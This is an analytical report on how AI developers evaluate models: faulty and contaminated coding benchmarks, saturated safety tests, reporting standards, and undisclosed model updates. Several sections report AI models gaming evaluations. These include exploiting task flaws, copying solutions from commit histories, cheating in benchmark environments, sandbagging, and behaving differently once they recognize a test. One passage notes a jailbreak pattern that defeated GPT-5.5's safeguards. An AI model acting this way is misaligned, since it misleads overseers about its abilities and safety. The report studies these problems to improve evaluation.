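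By February 2026 the leading models had nearly equal scores. In a table that Anthropic published that month, the top three were 80.9%, 80.8% and 80.0%. With 500 tasks, the standard error of a score in that range is about 1.8 points, so the test was no longer separating those models. Someone had to look at the tasks that models were still failing to tell whether this was saturation or stagnation, because the scores alone were not enough.

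OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports a review of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 49 tasks, the hidden tests required details that the description never specified, such as the exact name of a new function. In 26, the tests checked for extra features that the description didn't mention, and 7 tasks had other problems.

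That makes 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The 59% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model struggled with them. A test that rejects correct answers makes any task look hard, so faulty tasks were bound to be over-represented in that group. The 16% is a minimum, because this audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. o3 passed those reliably, so their tests must accept at least some solutions, but they might also accept wrong ones.

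If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The leading score of 80.9% means about 405 tasks passed, which would leave only about 13 to gain.

However, models could pass some of the faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which software release had introduced it. If all 31 were among the 82 faulty tasks, and GPT-5.2's overall score was 80.0%, or 400 tasks, then it solved 369 of the 418 sound tasks, or 88%, and failed 49. That would leave more to measure than the simple calculation suggests, because the passes on faulty tasks raised the overall score.

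Those 31 passes also first made OpenAI suspect contamination, its other reason for retiring the test. To look for more evidence, it had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced details of both the description and the fix. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorized, or what the scores would be without those tasks, so outsiders don't know how much contamination raised the scores.

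Over-strict tests make a model look less capable than it is, while contamination makes it look more capable. In a safety decision, underestimating the model is usually the more dangerous error, because the developer may leave out a needed precaution.

### SWE-bench Pro, recommended and then retracted

In the February notice, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI. OpenAI's probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in the newer test, but it had not yet audited the tasks as it had the old ones. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also adopted SWE-bench Pro for its public dashboard. It explained in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that the test would give a clearer signal and help ground discussions of AI safety.

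OpenAI withdrew the recommendation four and a half months later, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July 2026, the week the company released GPT-5.6 Sol. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI had these reviewed twice. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken (27.4% of all 731 tasks). Separately, five engineers looked at each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI rounds the result to about 30%. The other 445 tasks were not reviewed this way, so the true number could be higher.

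The best model scored 80.3%, or 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the broken tasks if 200 are broken, and at least 105 if 249 are. If the broken tasks were impossible to pass, the maximum score would be 72.6% with 200 broken tasks and 65.9% with 249.

The model could pass many of the broken tasks partly because "broken" covers both tests so strict that they reject good work and tests so weak that they accept an incomplete fix. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, and the agents in 4.1%, or about 30. Even if the model passed all of those, dozens of its passes were on tasks with a different main fault. There, it may have guessed the unstated requirement, remembered the original fix, or found the answer in material it could access. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports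 that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past changes to the code.

A score of 80% on this benchmark therefore includes some tasks that the model passed without solving and leaves out some that it solved but was marked as failing. Knowing that 30% of the tasks are broken isn't enough to determine whether the score is too high or too low.

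### How good were the two notices?

San Joaquin and colleagues' list is a fair standard for judging these notices, although OpenAI never undertook to follow it.

| Item | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Full or partial | Full, for leading models | Unclear: OpenAI withdrew its recommendation but did not tell others to stop |
| Reasons and evidence | Faulty tests and contamination, with counts and worked examples | Four kinds of fault, counted by two methods |
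| Parts that remain valid | Not stated | Not stated |
| Timeline | Immediate | Immediate |
| Replacement | SWE-bench Pro | None, only a call for new benchmarks |
| Past results | Recent gains increasingly reflect exposure in training; no corrected scores | Developers should "carefully examine results" |
| Appeal | None | None |

OpenAI did best at explaining its reasons. Few evaluators publish this much detail about what is wrong with a test, and in the second notice OpenAI openly admitted that its advice in the first was bad. It did worst at dealing with past results, which matter most to someone reading an old system card. If OpenAI had published the identifiers of the 82 faulty tasks, anyone who had kept a model's task-by-task results could have recalculated its score on the other 418.

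Partial retirement was a realistic option for SWE-bench Pro. Removing every task that the engineers called broken would leave 482, nearly as many as SWE-bench Verified had. The case was weaker for Verified, because the remaining tasks would have come from the same much-discussed public projects, and models would still have memorized some of the answers.

The lack of an appeal process also matters more for SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified and could reasonably retire it, but SWE-bench Pro belongs to Scale AI. Under the framework, OpenAI was a third party judging another company's work, and Scale AI should have had a formal way to respond.

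Neither notice gave other developers time to adjust. The 2025 paper's two mock retirement reports, for earlier forms of SWE-bench, allow three and six months between the announcement and the date it takes effect. One of them recommends SWE-bench Verified as the replacement, so it too would have sent readers to a test that OpenAI retired within a year. A notice also has limited reach without an official list to support it. Nearly two months after the retraction, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still had a section on SWE-bench Pro.

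### When a safety test saturates

Retiring a saturated coding test removes a way to rank models. Many safety evaluations are meant instead to rule out a dangerous ability. The evaluator picks an easier task that anyone capable of the dangerous one could do. A model that fails the easier task, despite a proper effort to get its best work, very probably can't do the dangerous one. Passing doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. Once models reach the test's ceiling, the evaluator has good reason to stop relying on it, but has also lost the grounds for saying that those models are safe.

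*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes a case from 2025, when OpenAI reported results for o3 on four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI openly described one test as "reaching saturation" but named no replacement, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI nevertheless judged that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and didn't explain what evidence showed that o3 hadn't reached that point.

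Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has the fullest account of what happens after tests saturate, because its tests did so in three areas at once.

The model's scores on AI research tests had roughly reached the level at which Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out the ability to "fully automate the work" of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic relied instead on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of the 16 thought the model had that ability. It gave its reason openly and also disclosed that an experimental scaffold had more than doubled the model's performance on one automated test, which weakens its case that the model lacked the ability.

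METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that survey inadequate. The lowest-risk answer available to employees was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covers everything from no risk to nearly even odds. Five of the 16 employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up with those five but not with anyone who had given a reassuring answer, and one of the five never directly answered the question. METR thought the survey's title and wording might also have nudged people towards low answers.

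METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, from its own testing and from months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field of research. A company doesn't have evidence from public use when it decides whether to release a model.

In biology, Anthropic wrote that its automated tests for the more serious threshold were "largely saturated" and no longer useful for ruling it out. It relied mainly on expert red-teaming and uplift trials, which compare people who have the model's help with people who don't, or with users of an earlier model. These methods provide better evidence than automated tests but are slow and expensive. In one trial, experts using the model wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had earlier said that an average below 4.5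 would be an important warning sign. For this card, it lowered the cutoff to 1.8, arguing that this better reflected the difficulty of carrying out a protocol in a real laboratory.

The groups using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, which is above both the old and new warning thresholds, so the change made no difference this time. A later model whose groups average three failures would have triggered the old warning but won't trigger the new one. Anthropic disclosed the change and the reason for it, so readers can anticipate this effect. It was less open about some of the tests it dropped. It explained that it had omitted biology tests that saturated during testing of the previous model, but it did not list them there, so a reader would have to compare two long documents to identify them.

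Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's current cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could no longer use them to track progress. It had no replacements ready and promised harder tests and closer monitoring. By September, its card for the next generation of models listed four cyber capability tests, including one on exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser.

A saturated test is weak evidence of either danger or safety. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, who had concluded by late 2025 that public hacking benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless". His company sells a rival form of testing, but his criticism is specific. He argues that the benchmarks cover only the bare fundamentals and come nowhere near measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real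 environment.

Tests of safeguards work the other way round, because a perfect score is the good result. OpenAI reported in its card for GPT-5.5 Instant that its standard tests of whether models produce forbidden content had become relatively saturated, so it had replaced them with conversations based on difficult examples from real use. It explained that it chose these because existing models were handling them badly.

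When no good test of an ability is left, a developer can stop arguing that the model lacks it and act as if the model has it. Anthropic did this in part with Claude Opus 4.6. It maintained that the model was below its AI research threshold, but still wrote the report on sabotage risk that its policy required for models above it. By September 2026 it was also treating its strongest models as able to help people with basic training make known biological weapons, and applying the matching safeguards. This is more burdensome than finding a test that gives a more favorable result, but the safety claim then depends on the safeguards, which people can keep testing.

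San Joaquin and colleagues' report format needs another entry for safety tests, giving the claim that depended on the retired test and the evidence that now supports it. For Claude Opus 4.6's ability to do AI research, the entry would have listed "a survey of 16 staff" as the evidence, and readers could have quickly judged how much weaker the survey was than the test it replaced.

### Who should decide

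A developer that retires tests of its own models chooses which evidence the public will see. San Joaquin and colleagues worry mostly that developers keep bad benchmarks too long, because dropping one breaks the continuity of a leaderboard and undermines past claims. With safety tests, developers are instead tempted to drop a test just as its results become alarming.

When OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, its GPT-5.2 was 0.9 points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. That gap was too small to mean much, and the faults in the tests are real whoever was ahead, though it's possible to suspect that OpenAI dropped the benchmark because it was losing.

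In its September card, Anthropic announced, against its own interest, that it would drop a test with a seemingly reassuring result. The test measures whether models can design DNA fragments that evade the screening done by gene-synthesis companies, and Claude Mythos 5.1 had met all the criteria for only 1 of 10 pathogens. Anthropic had come to doubt that the automatic grading reflected real biology, since it could fail designs that would work and pass others that would not. The company gave notice one release ahead and published the last results, which is close to the practice set out in the 2025 framework. It named no replacement, but the loss is small because it already assumes the model has this ability.

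The same card shows how a developer can use saturation to set aside a bad result. On a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are fair, and simulated people may well be easier to persuade than real ones. But if the test was meant to rule the ability out, it failed to do so, and calling the result "inconclusive" understates that failure.

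Developers are usually left to decide because they are said to have the best data, and for SWE-bench Verified that was largely true. OpenAI had 64 runs of o3 on every task and the money to pay six engineers to read each problem. It could also read GPT-5.2's private reasoning, where it found the model recalling a software release. Outsiders rarely have such data, money or access. But OpenAI's contamination probe also worked on two rivals' models, whose inner workings it presumably couldn't see, and Artificial Analysis had found reason to drop SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI did. OpenAI also says that AI agents now make such faults much easier to find.

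The developer's data gives it good reason to propose retiring a benchmark, but others should be able to check the decision. Publishing the verdict on each task would allow this, and an independent auditor could examine tasks that are too dangerous to publish. The auditor's terms of access would still matter. For example, Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of its survey, though it let the review appear without redactions.

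Before testing a model, a developer can also publicly commit to what score will count as saturated and what it will do if the model reaches that score. Anthropic had set the threshold for its influence test in advance. If it had also committed then to a follow-up trial with human subjects, a saturated result would have led to more evidence instead of a judgement call.

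## Stating what an evaluation does not show

A developer can choose a sound test, log every change to it and still overstate what the result means. Most system cards include some caveats, but readers also need to know which limits apply to a particular result, and whether each one makes the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### Where a result can mislead

Sampling error is the easiest limit to state, because there is a formula for it. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons that Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 4. A model that got 23 of the 33 right would score 70%, with a 95% interval from about 54% to 85%. If its successor scored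 80%, the difference could easily be due to chance.

A model can also look safe because testers did too little to bring out its abilities, a process they call elicitation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests by the AI Security Institute in which models attacked simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report such a score as a lower bound, along with the budget.

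Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A reader who saw only one of these numbers would not know how much the result depends on how METR treats cheating.

A report should name the exact model snapshot tested and list the safeguards that were active. A model that refuses dangerous questions will fail a test of dangerous knowledge even if it knows the answers, so OpenAI wants reports to give the number of refusals. In a test of the safeguards themselves, the main limit on what the result shows is how hard the attackers tried. The AI Security Institute's experts found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to answer all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied,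 and they built custom software to reuse it across requests. A tester who had tried only simple prompts could have claimed only that the safeguards resist those.

Readers can see that a model beat its predecessor, but without a human score for comparison, they can't tell whether it is capable enough to worry about.

All of these tests measure a safer substitute for the harm itself, such as written answers about laboratory work. Researchers use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings and finds that construct validity is a recurring problem. One of those studies showed that scores on AI safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so a model can score higher on a "safety" test just by becoming more capable.

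Tests can also miss failures that occur in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained for long-running tasks and released to some of its staff. The staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on these failures.

Finally, an evaluation report should include the result that would have changed the developer's decision. If no score would have led the developer to add a safeguard or delay the release, the test played no part in the decision, and readers should know that.

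### The STREAM standard

STREAM is a checklist for reporting most of these limits in tests of chemical and biological misuse. McCaslin and colleagues published it in 2025 as *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and leading AI companies. It comes with examples of good reporting and a three-page template for developers to fill in. The first version covers only benchmarks, not red-teaming or uplift trials.

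The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What a report should give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat the test relates to; the results that would rule the ability in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions; how the creators wrote and checked the grading criteria; who or what graded the answers, and how reliably |
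| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version; the active safeguards; the techniques used to bring out the ability |
| Performance | 3 | Average or best scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human scores and how the testers recruited the people, or a reason for having none and another comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion; what would have falsified it; a forecast for near-term models; the time allowed to interpret results before release; notable disagreements |

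An assessor marks each applicable criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Partial credit requires everything on a list of minimum elements, and full credit also requires most or all of a longer list. The assessor marks the first five groups of criteria separately for each test, and the interpretation group once for the whole report. A developer that withholds a detail as too sensitive can still earn credit if it gives that reason and an outside party vouches for the missing material.

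The marks measure how well a developer reports a test, so a crude test described fully can outscore an excellent one described briefly.

### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues, who had also helped write the standard, applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately and wrote down their reasons, and then all three settled the disagreements. Only one person did the first scoring of the Gemini report. The team sent the results to the companies for comment before finalizing them.

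All three reports came out before STREAM existed, so the developers were not trying to meet it. The reports were also among the most detailed of their time, and other companies published less or nothing.

| Item | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria at least partly met for a single test | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | 11 of 23 at best | 5 of 19 at best |
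| Human score on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Sample question | No | No | No |
| Full account of elicitation | No | No | No |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | No | Thresholds for individual tests only | No |

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion at least partly, and for eight of those, at least one report met it fully. The total is 23 rather than 28, apparently because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading. A developer could therefore have improved its report a good deal just by copying its rivals' reporting practices. None of the reports met the other seven criteria, which is harder to explain by accidental omission alone. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may fear helping attackers, leaking test questions into training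 data or giving away commercial secrets.

The Gemini report shows how leaving out human scores can make a model's results look much less worrying. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so its chart showed a modest improvement from one generation to the next. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. However, the experts' virology score came from a harder format than the one Gemini took, so that comparison favors the model.

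The report says Anthropic's 33 weapons questions covered "specific steps of the weaponization pathway", but a reader can't tell from this whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. One sample question, with the dangerous details blacked out, would have made this clear while revealing little of the test.

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time, and some later cards fill gaps they found. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a changelog and separates the tests OpenAI used to assess each level of biological risk from those it ran only for information. Anthropic published a warning cutoff for its virus-protocol trial of Claude Opus 4.6, but after Grok 4, xAI stopped naming the software behind its hacking test. Someone would have to score the 2026 cards with the same rubric to establish whether reporting has improved overall.

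### Who ran the test, and on what terms

STREAM covers little about the testers, such as who paid them and whether the developer could veto their report. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format for reporting this context, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with 10 experts. A developer could publish an audit card separately or as part of a system card. The card covers the testers' expertise and background, the scope and method of the test, their access and resources, their selection and pay, and any independent review. It should also justify the main choices and state the assumptions and limitations behind them.

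An audit card also includes an expiry condition, which lists the changes that would make the result out of date, such as further training of the model or a new use for it. System cards rarely need one on release day, but people quote them for years afterwards.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, written by developers and outside testers, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive) on each component. Limitations had the highest average, at 1.30, followed by scope at 1.25 and method at 1.15. Access averaged only 0.35, and integrity, which covers selection and pay, only 0.15. Thirteen reports had nothing about access and 17 had nothing about integrity. As with STREAM, the scores measure disclosure, so a report that states and justifies that it had no review gets full marks for review.

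METR's (2026) summary of its tests on GPT-5.6 Sol includes much of what the earlier reports left out. It begins with a note that METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR then lists what OpenAI provided, including a version of the model without guardrails and access to its raw written reasoning. METR also warns that the time-horizon result depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating, because it detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Readers know that OpenAI could have asked for changes to the post, but they still can't tell whether it did.

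### Models that recognize tests

Models can often detect when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models then underperform on tests of dangerous ability (sandbagging) or act more cooperatively than they otherwise would. A result from such a test may not reflect how the model behaves in ordinary use.

OpenAI gives an example from Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception. Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still scored between 99.6% and 100%, so there was little sign that it was underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of the samples with this incentive, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves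 as its developers intend. Apollo found no such signs in comparison samples without the incentive. The model may have answered honestly because it recognized the test.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in real use. All six models made the right choice less often in the tests than in comparable situations in real use. The tests therefore made the models look less safe than they were in use, while most people worry that tests make models look safer than they are.

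Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the test's true purpose raised success rates substantially, and naming a false purpose lowered them. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* reports that one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test was about respecting warnings, and 18% when told that the same test was about resisting prompt injection.

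The likely explanation is that a model guesses what the examiner wants and concentrates on that. The gap between tests and production was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong guess. But the 92% is no better an estimate of real behaviour, because agents at work are not told which warning they are about to meet.

Other models may err in the opposite direction. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports adding one sentence to a task that tempts models to cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers one added line in one environment. The result also conflicts with OpenAI's less than it first appears to, because "agent behaviour" hints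 at the test's purpose.

A model's output doesn't reliably show whether it has recognized a test, either. According to the trade outlet Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol expressed awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognized tests less often, or it may only have mentioned them less often. According to SEIKOURI, OpenAI reported on 3 December that each new generation of its models recognizes or suspects tests more often. If so, a model may recognize a test that its predecessor took as real, and developers have to check for this with every release.

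A system card should therefore state, for each test of behaviour:

- how often the model showed signs of recognizing the test, and whether the testers looked for them in its written reasoning
- what purpose the model thought the test had, where it voiced one
- how the score changed when testers told the model about the test or its purpose
- how the model behaved in comparable real use, or that no comparison exists yet
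- whether the developer discounted the result because of any of this

The fourth item is hard to provide before release, when the new model has no real users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a partial remedy. OpenAI uses anonymized conversations with a recent model to simulate how the new model would behave in deployment. This makes the test more like ordinary use, though past conversations can't cover tasks that people will attempt only once a stronger model is available.

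### One claim, written twice

Developers often describe a test score as if it were a fact about the model. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong post about that model's system card, criticizes OpenAI for calling Astra "better aligned" than its predecessor when the evidence was a higher score on one measure. The post argues that OpenAI should say "better on the evals" if that is what it means.

The 2025 card for o3 contains a result that shows how much the wording matters. OpenAI had given o3 and the older o1 a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory protocols, and both scored 59%. As a bare claim, that becomes:

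> o3 is no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments.

With its limits, it could read:

> On an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 and o1 both scored 59%. We asked for one correct answer per question, which is easier than asking for all of them, and both models may have reached the ceiling of this format. o3 could still be better at this work. The test uses written questions, so it can't show how much either model would help someone in a laboratory.

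OpenAI could have written the second version at the time, because its card already noted the single-answer format. SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the test, later gave both models the harder format it recommends, in which they must identify every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the claim that didn't mention the format was probably wrong, though the second version still holds.

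The longer version still lacks some details that only OpenAI could supply, such as the confidence interval, which safeguards were active and the score that would have changed the risk rating. Reed and colleagues praise the same card for clearly explaining how OpenAI had altered another test, ProtocolQA, so this level of detail was practical.

### When caveats protect the publisher

A developer could follow all this advice and produce forty pages of caveats that nobody reads. The public would remember only the headline, and if the model later caused harm, the developer could use the caveats as a disclaimer.

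The record partly supports this objection. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 20 reports they studied acknowledged limitations, but only eight did so comprehensively. The reports mostly discussed limitations in general terms, without relating them to particular choices of method. A typical example, from the o3 card, is that "evaluations represent a lower bound for potential capabilities". That is true of almost any test of ability, and readers can't tell from it whether the real ability is slightly or far above the score. The AI Security Institute gave a more specific caveat when it found that performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. From this, readers can learn where the test stopped and that a better-funded attacker would probably do better.

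A caveat is informative when it gives the direction of the likely error, its rough size and its effect on the decision. Developers can put the one or two caveats that might overturn a conclusion in the same paragraph as the conclusion, and move the rest to an appendix for specialists. This would make the conclusion harder to quote without its main limitation, whether or not it reduced public trust.

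The statement of what would have changed the decision is the hardest to use as a disclaimer, because outsiders can hold the developer to it when the next model's results come out. That may be partly why all three 2025 reports omitted it, even though general warnings were common. Developers could make room for it by deleting any caveat that would fit equally well in a rival's system card.

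## Linking a published result to the system people use

Even a carefully worded result describes only the system the evaluators tested. Developers keep changing their systems after release, often under the same name, so the model someone uses may behave differently from the one described in its system card. Readers need a way to tell whether the card still applies before they rely on it.

### What can change behind a name

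People use the word "model" for several parts working together. The central part is the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and a developer can replace them without customers having to do anything. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the Chinese developer put a retrained model behind the name deepseek-v4-flash on 31 July 2026, and customers who kept using that name got the new model.

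A developer can also change other parts of the system without changing the model's weights. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation, and one new sentence in it can change the answers everyone gets. A safety filter, usually a separate program, blocks some questions or answers. Routing determines which of several models replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card* (2025) describes an automatic setting that picks a model for each query, and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* mentions switching to safer models when sensitive conversations began with other models. A company can also store the weights at lower numerical precision (quantization), which makes the model cheaper to run and may alter its answers.

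Many of these changes are improvements, as are many changes to tests, but even a better filter makes the old results out of date.

When a model's test results change, outsiders often can't tell why. TAIRC's *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, a post from a research nonprofit, describes a hypothetical public agency that tests a model on Friday, repeats the test on Monday and gets materially different answers. The developer may have changed something, the answers may vary by chance, or the agency's test may be flawed. Without a record of versions, the agency has no good way to tell which explanation is right.

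### Snapshots, aliases and silent updates

To repeat a test on the same model, an evaluator needs a snapshot, a fixed and identifiable state of that model. Many developers also offer aliases, names that point to the newest snapshot. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said that the company usually moved an alias to a new snapshot within a week of its release. It recommended naming the exact snapshot in any product that had to behave consistently.

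A model's name does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. On Anthropic's own service, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, because the company dropped dates from its snapshot names with the 4.6 generation. Anthropic says it is a common misconception that the newer names can be switched to a different snapshot, and states that it does not update "the weights or configuration of an existing model ID".

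*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change to a deployed system that the provider has not publicly tied to a named version and a date. An unannounced change to a filter counts even if the weights stay the same, while new weights with a dated announcement do not.

### What developers publish

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers on 29 questions about their public records, including version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety evaluations. They also scored seven hosting firms, which run models made by others, on four separate questions. One author did all the scoring, and the other later checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not rescore the companies.

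The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44%, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. (Meta's service was open only to a waitlist for part of the study, which limited what the rater could check.) The individual answers are more useful than the totals:

| What the developer does | How many |
|---|---|
| Gives its models dated or versioned names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes safety figures | 7 of 9 |
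| Documents a name that customers can pin to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested | 1 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 of 9 |
| Discloses which snapshot its chatbot is running | 0 of 7 |

Anthropic identifies the snapshot it tested, writing in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released version. However, some scores for dangerous abilities are the highest across several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Taking the highest score is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but customers can't match that score to the model they are using.

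The zero for outside confirmation depends on a strict reading of the question. The wording in the scorecard requires only that someone could use public information to match the served model to a published evaluation, and for Opus 4.7 they arguably could. Abraham and Bucknall withheld the point because customers have only Anthropic's word that the weights, prompt and filter are the ones it tested. No developer could meet that standard just by writing a better system card. The "1 of 9" is harder to excuse, because a developer can name the tested snapshot in one line.

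The same model can also differ between hosting firms. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not, so GPT-5 can behave differently on the two. Together AI discloses that it runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, but the other six hosts, including Groq, don't disclose the precision they use. Hosts also keep models for different lengths of time. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's service listed it for another 143 days.

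### GPT-5 and deepseek-chat

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores by category for several variants, with labels such as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Customers can query a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI did not connect that name to either label, so an auditor who tests the snapshot can't tell which of the published scores, if any, belong to it. The auditor also can't find out which revision of OpenAI's usage policies applied to the tested model, because the policies cover the company's whole service.

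In October 2025, OpenAI came closer to linking its published results to the model people were using. On 3 October it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and 24 days later it published test results for the old and new versions side by side. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 93% on a mental health test and from 51% to 98% on a test of emotional reliance. OpenAI built both tests from cases its models were handling badly, so the August version's low scores don't represent ordinary conversations. A few results got slightly worse, including the rate of made-up answers to factual questions, which rose from 49% to 52%. Between the update and the addendum, the original system card described an earlier model than the one ChatGPT used by default.

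This is nearly what a changelog for a deployed model should contain. But OpenAI called the two versions gpt-5-aug-15 and gpt-5-oct-3, and did not explain how they relate to the snapshot dated 7 August that customers could call. By December, OpenAI had gone back to labels without dates, such as gpt-5.2-instant, in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

DeepSeek's record is strong where OpenAI's is weak. From May 2024 to December 2025, DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for ten successive releases. In April 2026 it used the name for an eleventh and announced that it would discontinue the name in July. Some releases brought large changes. With the March 2025 release, for example, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 39.6% to 59.4%.

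DeepSeek published the date and version of each of these changes, so they were not silent by Abraham and Bucknall's definition. An evaluator who recorded the date of a test can look up which model answered. Without the date, a result for "deepseek-chat" could belong to any of eleven models. DeepSeek keeps a good record of versions, but its entries for that name include no safety scores, and it is one of the two developers in the scorecard that publish no safety figures at all.

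A version number in a model's name doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same. DeepSeek introduced the name deepseek-v4-flash for a preview in April 2026, moved it to the finished model in July, and in September began routing requests for it to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture.

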